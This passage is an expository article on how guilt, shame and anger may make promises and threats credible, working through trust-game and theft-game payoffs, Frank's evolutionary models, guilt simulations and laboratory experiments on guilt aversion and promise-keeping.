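# Guilt, shame and anger as commitment devices that make promises and threats credible

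## Why promises and threats need backing

A commitment problem arises when someone would gain if others believed his promise or threat, but will have reason not to carry it out when the time comes. These problems occur in lending, wage bargaining, crime and war. People solve many of them with contracts and other outside arrangements. Some theorists hold that emotions, chiefly guilt, shame and anger, solve others.

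The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave an extreme example in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A kidnapper would like to let his prisoner go, and the prisoner would gladly promise silence in return. Once free, though, the prisoner would have every reason to go to the police. Both men know this beforehand, so the kidnapper can't rely on the promise. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to give the kidnapper grounds for blackmail, either by confessing to something he has already done or, if he has nothing to confess, by committing such an act in front of him.

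The prisoner is worse off here because he is free to talk. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining*, the 1956 article where the case first appeared, applies the same idea to company law. Textbooks count the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow.

A promise or threat is credible when others have good reason to expect its maker to carry it out. A commitment device is anything that would leave the maker worse off for breaking the promise or dropping the threat, or that makes doing so impossible. The prisoner's confession and the company's exposure to lawsuits are both commitment devices.

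### A promise in numbers

Game theorists use the trust game to study the kidnapper's difficulty. In this game, a trustor may hand over money, which then grows, and a trustee decides how much to return. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, treats the kidnapper as the trustor and the prisoner as the trustee.

In one version of the trust game, the trustee can only honour the trust or betray it. If the trustor stays out, each player gets 5. If she trusts him and he honours it, each gets 10. If he betrays her, he gets 14 and she gets 0. The game is one-shot, meaning that the players have no later dealings. Each cares only about money and knows that the other does too.

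We can solve the game by starting from the last move. Once the trustee holds the money, he gets 14 if he betrays the trustor and 10 if he doesn't, so he betrays her. The trustor can work this out in advance, so she stays out and gets 5 rather than trusting him and getting 0. Both end up with 5, although each could have had 10.

A promise beforehand changes none of these payoffs. It is cheap talk, a message that is free to send and binds no one, so a trustee who plans to betray would send it as readily as one who does not. The trustee himself loses by this, because he would be 5 better off if he could give up the option of taking 14.

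The figures simplify a game from Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises & Partnership* (2006). In their version, a trustor whose partner honours her trust gets 12 with probability 5/6 and nothing with probability 1/6, for an average of 10. A trustor who gets nothing therefore cannot tell betrayal from bad luck.

### A threat in numbers

A threat needs backing when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. A homeowner who tells a burglar that she will call the police needs no backing, because she would want to call them anyway.

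Suppose a thief can take something that gains him 6 and loses the owner 6. The owner can retaliate, which would lose him another 4 and the thief 10. After the theft, a calm owner compares a loss of 6 if he lets it go with a loss of 10 if he retaliates, and he lets it go. The thief foresees this and steals. If the thief were certain of retaliation, he would expect a net loss of 4 and would not steal, and the owner would lose nothing. Any chance of retaliation above 60 per cent is enough to deter him, because if he puts that chance at *p*, he expects 6 − 10*p* from stealing.

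In the working draft *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) study a game with the same structure. The first player can settle for 7 and leave the second 13, or grab 17 and leave the second 3. After a grab, the second player can accept the 3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, the first player grabs and the second accepts, even if the second threatened beforehand to punish.

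Promises and threats differ in what they require once they succeed. A trustee who wins trust must still give up the extra 4, but an owner whose threat works never has to retaliate. He can therefore threaten something ruinous, provided that the thief believes him. Schelling pointed out that a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe. If the threat fails, the theft has already happened, deterrence no longer serves a purpose, and both parties would prefer to forget the threat.

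### The ordinary remedies and where they fail

A contract adds a penalty for breaking a promise. If a court would make the trustee pay more than 4 for betrayal, honouring the trust becomes the better choice. Schelling described cases where contracts fail. Courts refuse to enforce some agreements, and a contractor with no assets cannot pay damages. Often nobody can check whether a promise was kept, as when a voter sells his vote in a secret ballot or an employee agrees not to steal from stock. Weak promises also do harm before anyone breaks them. In work on contract law, Stone and Stremitzer discuss the prediction that people invest too little based on a promise when they think its maker will have a selfish reason to break it.

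Hostages can work without a court. In Raub's model the trustee first posts a hostage, something he will lose if he betrays, and he keeps his promise if the hostage is worth more to him than the temptation. In the trust game above the temptation is 14 − 10 = 4. With a hostage worth 5, betrayal leaves him with 9, so he honours the trust and gets 10. He posts the hostage willingly because it raises his payoff from 5 to 10. Raub's example is an employee who buys a house near a new job, which makes leaving early expensive.

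This remedy fails when people have nothing suitable to post, or when posting costs more than the bargain is worth (here, 5). The trustee might also lose the hostage without betraying anyone, a possibility that Raub's simplest model rules out. A kidnapper who holds a prisoner's shameful secret could use it even if the prisoner keeps his word, so a prisoner who confesses has to rely on the kidnapper's promise.

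If the same two people expect to meet again, the trustee has future trust to lose. If the trustor never trusts again after one betrayal, and each round is followed by another with probability *d*, a trustee who always honours trust expects 10/(1 − *d*) in total. One who betrays at once gets 14 and then 5 in every later round, for an expected total of 14 + 5*d*/(1 − *d*). Honouring trust is at least as good when *d* is 4/9 or more, which is slightly less than an even chance of meeting again. If the reward for betrayal rises from 14 to 50, the kind of temptation Raub calls a "golden opportunity", *d* must be at least 8/9.

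Repetition also fails when both players know which round is the last. The trustee will betray in that round, so the trustor will decline to take part in it. Good conduct in the second-to-last round therefore earns the trustee nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Schelling suggested turning a single exchange into a series of smaller ones. Two people who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross, but fear that the other will cheat, can split the sum into many small gifts and watch each other as they go, so that neither ever risks more than one small gift. Strict backward reasoning would still undo this arrangement. Nothing follows the last gift, so neither person has a reason to make it, which removes the reason to make the one before it, and so on back to the first.

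Reputation extends the effect of repeated dealings to people who only hear about them. An owner may retaliate against a thief today, even at a loss, because other thieves will learn of it. This requires an audience, later encounters in which the reputation matters, and conduct that outsiders can interpret. Reputation does not help a traveller who makes a promise to a stranger he will never meet again if nobody else will find out what he did. A visible loophole also weakens it. Schelling observed that people expect someone who can talk his way out of carrying out a threat to do so when the time comes.

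Daniel Ellsberg described four ways to make a threat credible in a 1959 lecture that RAND published in 1968 as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will lose if he doesn't follow through, leave the victim unsure which choice would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational.

### Games that strip the remedies away

Experimenters often remove these remedies by pairing strangers anonymously for a single game with real money, so any promise-keeping or retaliation must have some other cause. Much of the evidence comes from the trust game and three other designs.

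In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive offer, but responders frequently reject offers below half (Reed and DeScioli, 2017, *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*).

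In third-party punishment, an onlooker sees one player treat another unfairly and may pay to penalise the offender. The onlooker has lost nothing and recovers nothing by paying, so an onlooker who cared only about money would never pay.

### Guilt, shame and anger

Guilt is the painful sense of having wronged someone, and it pushes the wrongdoer to repair the harm by confessing, apologising or compensating the person harmed. Shame is the painful sense of having lost other people's respect. Being exposed, or imagining it, triggers shame and pushes a person to hide or to appease those who know.

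In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) distinguishes guilt from shame by timing. He follows the biologist Robert Trivers, who explained the moral emotions as strategies for trading favours. On this account, people feel guilt before they are discovered, when a confession is still evidence of sincerity, and shame afterwards, which leads them to show contrition publicly. Timing is a useful guide but does not settle every case. A man who has already been caught can still feel guilty towards the person he cheated, and people feel ashamed of poverty or failure when they have wronged nobody.

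Guilt could in principle make a trustee keep a promise even when no one will ever learn what he did, whereas shame needs at least an imagined audience. The contrast is less sharp if Trivers is right that, as Pinker reports, people feel guilty about private wrongs because those wrongs may become public. If so, guilt may have evolved to protect relationships and standing, even if the guilty person is thinking only of his victim.

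Anger is the response to a wrong against oneself. It feels like indignation and pushes a person to retaliate by breaking off the relationship or hurting the offender. Economists sometimes model anger with a different trigger, as Dufwenberg and colleagues do when they start from frustration, which arises when people do worse than they expected. An owner who was sure that the thief would come would not feel frustrated in this sense, though he might well feel wronged.

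### From outside penalties to inner ones

*The Trust Paradox* (James, 2001) sorts economists' solutions to the trust problem into explicit contracts, implicit contracts, repeated interaction and changes in what the players want. Emotions belong in the last group. Schelling had come close to this idea in 1956, when he wrote that one way to make a costly threat believable is to feign a thirst for revenge, an option "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful."

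Whether such a thirst counts as a commitment device depends partly on how the term is defined. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, reserve it for actions a person takes to hold himself to a choice. They object that calling an emotion a device treats one person as two, one who plans and one who suffers. The economist Robert Frank uses the term more broadly. The argument about emotions relies on his definition, under which the pain of breaking one's word can serve the same purpose as a fine.

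Fessler and Quintelier also argue that signals are more reliable when they rest on external penalties than on internal ones. Anyone can read a contract, but the trustor has to guess how bad the trustee would feel. Trivers saw the same weakness, since people who benefit when others trust their guilt or fear their anger have good reason to fake both emotions.

The claim to be tested is that guilt, shame and anger evolved at least partly because they make promises and threats credible where the ordinary remedies fail. Jack Hirshleifer argued for it in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and Frank in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). If they are right, some trustees feel bad enough about betrayal to pass up the extra 4, and some owners get angry enough to spend 4 on retaliation. Trustors and thieves must also be able to recognise such people in advance, and fakes must be rare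 or easy enough to spot that the signal is still worth heeding. Finally, people with these emotions must have done better over evolutionary time than people without them, despite what they lost by keeping promises and getting into fights they could have avoided.

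## Formal models of guilt and anger as commitment

In a 1971 paper on reciprocal altruism, the exchange of favours between unrelated individuals, Robert Trivers proposed that people evolved guilt because it makes cheating less attractive. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han explain in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023) that guilt encourages cooperation by making cheats suffer, whatever they gain materially. Trivers was considering partners who meet again and can withdraw their favours. Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank later argued that guilt and anger could benefit the person who feels them even in a single encounter, provided that the other party can anticipate them.

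Hirshleifer's 1987 paper, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, takes up an earlier exchange with the economist Gary Becker. Becker had argued that even a selfish child will look after the family's interests if a loving parent shares out the money afterwards. Hirshleifer replied in 1977 that this works only if the parent acts last. King Lear gave his kingdom away first, so he had nothing left to reward or punish his daughters with. The trustee acts last in the trust game, and the owner acts last in a theft, so their emotions are the ones that matter.

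Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, modeled people's tastes as developing according to how well they solve commitment problems. He gives the example of blushing, which may expose a lie and embarrass the liar. But where people have to trust one another, a reputation as a blusher can be a great advantage.

### Adding guilt to the trust game

In the trust game described earlier, the trustee gets 10 for honouring the trust and 14 for betraying it, and both players get 5 if the trustor stays out. Now suppose betrayal would also make the trustee feel guilty, and he would pay *g* to avoid the feeling. Betrayal is then worth 14 − *g* to him, so he honours the trust whenever *g* is above 4.

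If the trustor knows that *g* is above 4, working back from the trustee's last move now leads her to trust him, and both get 10. His promise is credible without a court or a hostage. With a guilt cost of 3, he would feel worse after betraying her but would still do it, so she would not trust him.

A trustee with a guilt cost of 6 never incurs it, because he doesn't betray anyone. He ends up with 10, while a trustee known to feel no guilt ends up with 5. Natural selection acts on this difference in material payoffs. Akdeniz and Van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, call such conduct "rationally irrational". Returning the money costs the trustee, but a commitment to return it benefits him because it changes what the trustor does. They point out that the mechanism requires neither kinship nor repeated dealings.

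The same calculation applies to shame, but if a trustee would feel ashamed only when others found out, the shame must be multiplied by the chance of discovery. Shame worth 10 then keeps him honest only if he thinks that chance is above 40 per cent.

### Adding anger to the theft game

A calm owner lets the theft go, because he loses 6 that way and would lose 10 if he retaliated. Suppose that letting it go would feel as bad to an angry owner as losing a further *a*. He retaliates if 6 + *a* is more than 10, which means *a* is above 4. A thief who knows that the owner will retaliate expects to lose 4 overall by stealing, so he leaves the owner alone and the owner loses nothing. If the thief fails to notice the owner's temper and steals anyway, the owner retaliates and loses 10, where a calm owner would have lost 6.

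Frank applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence, in a passage that The New York Review of Books quoted in its 1989 review of *Passions Within Reason*. A country that has suffered a first strike can no longer deter it, and retaliation would only make world destruction more likely. Deterrence therefore depends on the attacker believing that the victim might retaliate anyway.

Hirshleifer separated standing attitudes, such as benevolence and hatred, from reactions to what someone has done, such as gratitude and anger. Benevolence can lead the trustee to keep his promise in the trust game. If he values each unit of the trustor's money at more than 0.4 of his own, he prefers 10 each to 14 for himself and nothing for her. Hatred, however, does not make the threat effective. Suppose the owner hates the thief enough to pay 4 to make him lose 10 whether or not he steals. The thief then loses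 10 if he behaves and only 4 if he steals, so he steals. A threat deters only if the harm depends on the wrong, as it does with anger.

Anger can also improve a person's share in a bargain. Akdeniz and Van Veelen give the example of an ultimatum game in which 4 euros are divided in whole euros. A responder who will accept anything may get nothing. If the proposer knows that the responder will reject any offer below 2, the proposer does best to offer 2. The responder's gain comes at the proposer's expense, whereas a trustee's guilt makes both players better off.

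When people can choose whom to deal with, guilt attracts partners, because a trustor with two possible trustees will pick the one with a conscience. A reputation for anger drives partners away, since a proposer would rather face a responder who rejects fewer offers. Anger therefore works best against people who cannot easily deal with someone else, and against thieves, because driving them away is useful.

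### How well others must read character

So far the trustor has known what kind of trustee she faces. Suppose instead that she judges character correctly with probability *q* and trusts only those who look honest. A trustee with a conscience gets 10 if she reads him correctly and 5 if she doesn't, which averages 5 + 5*q*. A trustee without one gets 5 if she sees through him and 14 if she doesn't, which averages 14 − 9*q*. Conscience pays when

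5 + 5*q* > 14 − 9*q*, or *q* > 9/14, which is about 0.64.

For honest trustees to earn more than cheats, trustors must tell the two apart noticeably better than the 50 per cent expected by chance, though they can still make many mistakes. At 60 per cent accuracy, the honest trustee averages 8 and the cheat 8.6. At 70 per cent, the honest trustee averages 8.5 and the cheat 7.7.

The threshold for anger is similar. If thieves judge temper correctly with probability *q* and rob only owners who look calm, an angry owner loses 10(1 − *q*) on average and a calm one loses 6*q*. The angry owner loses less when *q* is above 0.625.

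Both thresholds change with the stakes. If betrayal yielded 50 instead of 14, a conscience would be an advantage only if accuracy exceeded 45/50, or 90 per cent. A conscience that people can read fairly well may therefore help in everyday dealings but be a handicap in rare, high-stakes ones.

The trustor also has to find it worthwhile to act on her judgement. She gains from trusting someone only if he is more likely than not to be honest. Suppose she judges trustees correctly 70 per cent of the time. If more than 70 per cent of trustees are honest, even one who looks dishonest is probably honest, so she trusts everyone, and cheats earn 14 while honest trustees earn 10. If fewer than 30 per cent are honest, even one who looks honest is probably a cheat, so she trusts nobody and everyone gets 5. Between those limits honest trustees do better than cheats, and their share rises until it reaches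 about 70 per cent.

The lower limit is a problem for any account of how conscience began. A few honest trustees in a population of cheats gain nothing from being 70 per cent readable, because trustors have no reason to trust anyone.

### Why honest people and cheats both persist

In Frank's population model, cooperators can give up part of their payoff to find out whom they are dealing with. Suppose two cooperators who work together get 4 each and two defectors get 2 each. A defector paired with a cooperator gets 6, and the cooperator gets 0. By giving up 1 unit, a cooperator can examine possible partners closely enough to be sure of finding another cooperator.

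A cooperator who scrutinizes potential partners in this way gets 4, minus 1 for the scrutiny, which leaves 3. One who takes the first partner available gets 4 if that partner is a cooperator and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4*h*, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population. A cooperator therefore does better without scrutiny when 4*h* is more than 3, which happens once cooperators make up more than three-quarters of the population.

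When the cooperators' share, *h*, is above three-quarters, nobody checks. Cooperators average 4*h* and defectors average 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 4*h* + 2. Defectors get 2 more, so their share grows. Below three-quarters, cooperators check and pair with one another, getting 3 each, while defectors are left to pair with each other and get 2, so the cooperators' share grows. The population therefore moves towards three-quarters cooperators from either side, and neither type disappears.

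The equilibrium share of cooperators falls from 87.5 per cent when scrutiny costs 0.5 to 62.5 per cent when it costs 1.5. If scrutiny costs 2 or more, cooperators who use it do no better than defectors and cannot increase their share. Frank concludes in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that the more it costs to detect character, the more defectors a society will contain. If every defector were born with a letter D on his forehead, defectors would have to deal with each other and would die out.

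Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, says that when everyone is honest, nobody watches for cheats, so any cheats who appear thrive. The few honest people in a population made up almost entirely of cheats go to great lengths to find one another and gain the benefits of trade. This improves on the 70 per cent reader, who could not get honesty started, but it generously assumes that scrutiny never fails and that a rare cooperator can always find another to work with.

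### Mimics

Even the most careful scrutiny would not detect a cheat who looked exactly like an honest person. The economist Arthur Robson examined a case of this kind in 1990. In a population of defectors, a few newcomers share a signal, the "secret handshake". They cooperate with anyone who gives the signal and defect against everyone else, so they do better than the population around them and spread. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, a later newcomer who gives the handshake and then defects does better still, and cooperation collapses. Joseph Harrington had already challenged Frank's model in a 1989 comment in the *American Economic Review*, which had also published the model.

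Frank replies that emotions are difficult to fake. The New York Review of Books reports his view that blushing and looking away are hard to suppress, so their absence is good evidence that someone is reliable. Collins adds Frank's argument from signalling theory that if people could easily copy the signs of an emotion, others would stop paying attention to those signs, and people would gain nothing by copying them.

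The trust game shows how much faking honesty must cost for honest people to do better than mimics. Suppose a cheat can pass for honest by spending *k*, and trustors trust anyone who looks honest. The cheat gets 14 − *k*, while an honest trustee gets 10. If *k* is below 4, mimics do better than honest people and multiply until they make up half of those who look honest, at which point trustors no longer gain by trusting appearances. If *k* is between 4 and 9, a person without a conscience gets more by faking one than the 5 he would get by cheating openly, but still less than an honest person. If *k* is above 9, no one gains by faking.

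Frank's reply therefore works only if the cost of faking exceeds the temptation, which is plausible when the temptation is small. If betrayal pays 50, faking has to cost more than 40, and it is hard to see why holding a steady gaze should become ten times harder because the prize is ten times larger. Nervousness might rise with the stakes, but so would the effort a cheat is willing to put into hiding it.

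Collins is unsure that faking is difficult enough even in ordinary cases, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. He suggests that fakers may fail mainly because others later find them out and stop dealing with them. If so, reputation is the main deterrent to cheating, and the emotional signal matters less than Frank supposed. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an arms race in which natural selection improves people's ability to detect cheats and to deceive. Frank argued that scrutiny will increase with the losses that cheats inflict, and by the same logic deception should increase with the gains from cheating. The arms race could end in a standoff, or either detection or deception could get ahead.

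The anger behind a threat can also be faked. Collins, in *Emotions*, illustrates anger as a commitment device with Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory", a plan to influence the North Vietnamese through what they believed about him. In the theft game, an owner who pretends to be furious deters a thief as well as one who really is. If the thief steals anyway, the bluffer doesn't retaliate and loses 6, while the furious owner retaliates and loses 10. Real anger has the advantage only if thieves can tell it from pretense, or if they test owners often enough to expose the bluffers.

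Akdeniz and Van Veelen grant that a mutant who only seemed committed would have an advantage when signals are noisy. They propose to set this difficulty aside and look at how people behave. They think evolution must have found some way for people to commit, because people reject unfair offers and return money to those who trusted them. That inference is only as strong as the case against other explanations of the same behaviour. Experiments can test whether strangers recognise cooperators, as in the 1993 study by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan that Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) revisited. *Emotions as strategic signals* raises the separate objection that the game theory behind Frank's account is unsound.

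### When nobody can see character

Economists have since generalised these models in the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, people act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. The trust game with a guilt cost works this way, because the guilt cost *g* affects what the trustee does, but only the money he earns affects whether his type spreads. Güth and Yaari found that a taste for reciprocity can spread when players know each other's preferences.

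Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya examined how much this depends on visibility in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). Their model pairs players at random and lets them observe each other's preferences always, never or sometimes. If players always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which here means that no other way of playing would give the population a higher average payoff. If they never do, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, where no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect.

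The trust game shows why honesty declines when character is hidden. If the trustor cannot tell honest trustees from cheats, she trusts everyone as long as more than half are honest. Cheats then earn 14 and honest trustees earn 10, so the share of honest trustees declines until it drops below half and she stops trusting anyone. From then on all trustees get 5, and honest trustees do no better than cheats.

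Akdeniz and Van Veelen describe a corresponding result for the ultimatum game, in which, without visible commitment, responders evolve to accept every positive offer and proposers evolve to offer the smallest amount possible or nothing. Some models avoid this result by adding errors or mutations. John Gale and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that rejecting a tiny offer costs a responder very little, so the habit can persist, and while it does, proposers do better to offer more. David Rand and colleagues developed a version with mutations in 2013. Akdeniz and Van Veelen object that when selection is strong, this model produces the offers people make in laboratories only if mutation rates are unreasonably high, and that when selection is weak, it has no predictive power.

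Guilt could still benefit a person without being visible to others if it offset impatience. Collins reports Frank's argument that people give too much weight to immediate rewards and that guilt counteracts this. Suppose the trust game continues after each round with probability 0.6, and that the trustor never trusts again after a betrayal. Honouring trust brings in 25 on average (10 now and 15 later), while betraying at once brings in 21.5 (14 now and 7.5 later). A trustee who counts later money at half its value values honouring trust at 17.5 and betraying at 17.75, so he betrays and ends up 3.5 worse off on average. Guilt that he weighs like a loss of 1 would be enough to make him honour trust.

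This works even if nobody can read the person's face, so it could explain how guilt became common before anyone relied on it as a signal. Natural selection might instead have made people more patient, but Frank replies that evolution builds on what is already there and need not find the best solution. The drawback for the commitment theory is that this argument explains guilt by the value of future dealings, so it gives no reason to expect honesty towards a stranger one will never meet again.

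### Simulations of guilt

In 2017, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues published a computer model in which populations of agents with competing strategies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents count their own wrongdoing, and when the count reaches a threshold they give up some of their payoff to relieve their guilt. According to Han's summary in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), agents who relieve their guilt regardless of what their partner feels lose out to agents who feel none, but cooperation thrives when agents relieve their guilt only with partners who also act on guilt.

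Cimpeanu and colleagues extended this model so that finding out what a partner feels reduces an agent's payoff. "Social" agents accept this loss and feel guilty only if their partner does too. "Non-social" agents avoid the loss and feel guilty regardless. Some guilty agents start to cooperate after their first defection, while others lose payoff to guilt and keep defecting. The remaining agents are unemotional and either always cooperate or always defect.

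With ten rounds, and with cooperation costing 1 and giving the partner 2, their formulas imply that social guilt can compete with every kind of persistent defector only if the cost of relieving guilt falls within a fairly narrow range. That range is 1 to 9 if monitoring partners is free, and about 1.06 to 3.5 if monitoring costs 0.5. If monitoring costs more than about 0.72, no level of guilt works.

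Even within this range, defectors can displace agents who feel guilt. Agents with non-social guilt do better than those with social guilt because they don't lose payoff to monitoring, but unemotional defectors then exploit them. Social guilt can return once the defectors have taken over. Very strong guilt gives unconditional cooperators an edge over guilty agents, and defectors exploit the cooperators. When any agent can meet any other, social guilt is therefore most common when guilt reduces an agent's payoff about as much as cooperating does, and non-social guilt does not evolve.

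Guilt does better when agents interact only with their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, social guilt dominated when monitoring reduced an agent's payoff only slightly and guilt reduced it by about 1 to 8. Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested networks of 1,000 agents in which a few had very many connections. In these networks, even non-social guilt became common when cooperation gave the partner 4 instead of 2, because guilty agents clustered together and had less contact with defectors.

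These results fit Trivers's account better than Frank's. The agents meet repeatedly and feel guilt only after defecting, so guilt repairs relationships rather than backing a promise made beforehand. The agents also cannot fake guilt. Sarita Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor included fakers in their model of guilt and apology. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents who err can apologise, and some apologise but keep defecting. They found that guilty apology is more likely to evolve when players interact over a long period, when apologising reduces a player's payoff by a small or moderate amount, and when guilt is hard to fake.

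### Five conditions for an emotion to back a promise or threat

The models imply that an emotion can make a promise or threat credible only if it meets five conditions.

1. The breach or the wrong must trigger it. A trustee who feels equally guilty whatever he does compares 14 − *g* with 10 − *g*, and he betrays as readily as someone who feels nothing.

2. It must outweigh the gain from breaking the promise or dropping the threat. The same person can therefore be reliable with 4 at stake and unreliable with 40.

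3. It must resist recalculation when the time comes. Reed and DeScioli note that people feel disgust at a dead cockroach even when they know that someone has sterilised it, which suggests that feelings can hold out against what a person knows. They also believe that emotions weigh costs against benefits, so that a starving hunter is less afraid of dangerous prey. If anger fades in the same way as retaliation becomes more expensive, it can back only cheap threats.

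4. It must last until the time to act. An owner who can't reach the thief for a month needs to stay angry for a month. Guilt has to work in advance, because the trustee decides before he has done anything to feel guilty about. If he underestimates how bad he will feel, he betrays the trustor and regrets it afterwards.

5. Others must be able to recognise it, though they needn't be certain. The trustor gains by trusting once she thinks honesty more likely than not, and the thief stays away once he puts the chance of retaliation above 60 per cent. A face, a history of past conduct or the word of a mutual acquaintance could each be enough.

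## Laboratory experiments on guilt and kept promises

If guilt discourages people from breaking promises, they should often keep their word to a stranger even when they would gain by breaking it and nobody would find out. Strangers should also be more willing to trust someone who has made a promise. Experimenters have tested both predictions by letting trustees send a message before a one-shot trust game.

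### A note to a stranger

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) anonymously paired students seated on opposite sides of a classroom aisle at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The students played the trust game described earlier, with payoffs in dollars. If a trustor's partner honoured her trust, a die roll decided whether she got $12 or nothing.

In some sessions the trustee could first write the trustor a note in his own words, and in others only the trustor could write. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran sessions in which each player got $7 rather than $5 if the trustor stayed out, which made trusting less attractive. Each version had between 42 and 49 pairs.

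| Version | Trustors who came in | Trustees who honoured trust | Pairs that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for staying out, no notes | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5, trustee may write | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5, trustor may write | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 for staying out, no notes | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7, trustee may write | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Notes from trustees made both players more cooperative, while notes from trustors had no reliable effect. Charness and Dufwenberg counted any statement of intent by a trustee as a promise and classed everything else as empty talk or no message. Across the two payoff versions, 79 per cent of the trustees who promised honoured the trust, against 33 per cent of those who could have promised but didn't. But one trustee who wrote mainly about having to do laundry honoured the trust, and another who wrote "You have my word" kept the $14.

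Even if trustworthy people are readier to make promises, that can't be the whole explanation, because it would not have raised the overall share of trustees who honoured trust. That share rose from 44 to 67 per cent in the $5 sessions and from 25 to 49 per cent in the $7 sessions.

Trustees might also have behaved well because the experimenters could see what they did. Cary Deck and colleagues tested this in *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* (2011) by repeating the experiment under a double-blind procedure, which hides each person's choice from the experimenters as well as the other players. Their results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

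The form of the promise seems to matter. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, point out that Charness and Dufwenberg found only small effects in a later experiment where trustees chose from prewritten messages.

### Guilt aversion

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results with a model they call guilt aversion. A guilt-averse person dislikes giving others less than he believes they expect. His guilt cost is his sensitivity to guilt multiplied by the shortfall:

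guilt cost = *s* × (what he believes she expects − what she gets)

In their game, a trustor whose partner honours her trust gets $10 on average. If the trustee believes that she puts the chance of this at *b*, he believes she expects 10*b*. Betrayal gives her nothing, so guilt over the shortfall lowers his payoff from betraying her by 10*sb*. He honours the trust if that payoff, 14 − 10*sb*, is less than the 10 he gets from honouring it, that is, if *sb* is above 0.4.

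A trustee with a sensitivity of 0.5 honours the trust if he thinks the trustor is 90 per cent sure that he will, because his guilt from betraying her would be 4.5, more than the 4 he would gain. If he thinks she is only 60 per cent sure, his guilt would be 3 and he betrays her. A trustee whose sensitivity is below 0.4 betrays her even if he thinks she is certain that he will honour the trust.

In the simpler model of the previous section, the guilt cost *g* was a fixed feature of the trustee's character. Here it depends on what he thinks the other person believes, and a promise can change that. If he promises and thinks she believes him, he would feel guiltier about betraying her, which gives her a reason to believe him. Charness and Dufwenberg therefore describe the promise as a commitment device.

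The same reasoning implies that a promise has no force if nobody believes it. If a trustor makes it plain that she expects to be cheated, the trustee feels less guilt about cheating and is more likely to do it. Charness and Dufwenberg accept that people can deceive without guilt where everyone expects deception, as in poker.

To test the model, they asked trustors to guess what share of trustees would honour trust. They then asked trustees to guess the average answer given by trustors who had chosen to trust, and paid $5 for a close guess. In all five versions, trustees who honoured trust believed trustors expected more of them. When trustees could write notes in the $5 game, those who honoured trust put the trustors' average guess at 73 per cent, and those who didn't put it at 45 per cent.

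The false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think and act as they do, could also explain this correlation. A trustee who has decided to honour the trust for a reason other than guilt may suppose that most trustees will do the same and that trustors know it. His choice would then shape his belief about what trustors expect. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that their design couldn't rule this out.

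### Telling people what their partners expect

In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2007, final version 2010), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues asked the players who stood to receive money how much they expected. They passed the answers to the players who would decide, so those players didn't have to guess. The recipients didn't know that anyone would see their answers, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

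In the first of three experiments, 84 students in Stockholm divided 120 kronor with strangers who had no say in the split. The second was a trust game in Bergen in which 88 trustees chose how much to return. The third repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's $5 game without notes, using 44 pairs. The correlations between what recipients expected and how deciders treated them were −0.08, 0.09 and −0.07, none distinguishable from zero.

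In the third experiment, 61 per cent of trustees honoured trust. Their partners had expected, on average, 42 per cent of trustees to do so, while the partners of those who betrayed trust had expected 46 per cent. Guilt aversion predicts the opposite difference. With 44 pairs, a weak positive relationship between partners' expectations and trustees' honouring of trust could have gone undetected, but a strong one probably would not have.

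These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people generally try to live up to whatever others expect of them. They are weaker evidence about promises, because none of the deciders had made one, and people who feel no duty to meet a stranger's expectations may still feel bound by expectations they created themselves.

### Switching partners after a promise

The main rival explanation to guilt aversion is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. Charness and Dufwenberg's own figures give this view some support. Trustees who promised were far more likely to honour trust than those who didn't (79 against 33 per cent), but the two groups' estimates of what trustors expected differed much less (63 against 55 per cent). By the formula, that difference in belief lowers the sensitivity to guilt needed to honour trust only from about 0.73 to 0.63.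 Nearly half the trustees would need a sensitivity between those two values for beliefs alone to explain the difference in behaviour.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Pairs of students in Jena, Germany, exchanged short messages before one of each pair was randomly picked as the decider. The decider had the same choice as Charness and Dufwenberg's trustees, but in euros, between keeping €14 and a generous option that paid him €10. Most students had promised to take the generous option if chosen.

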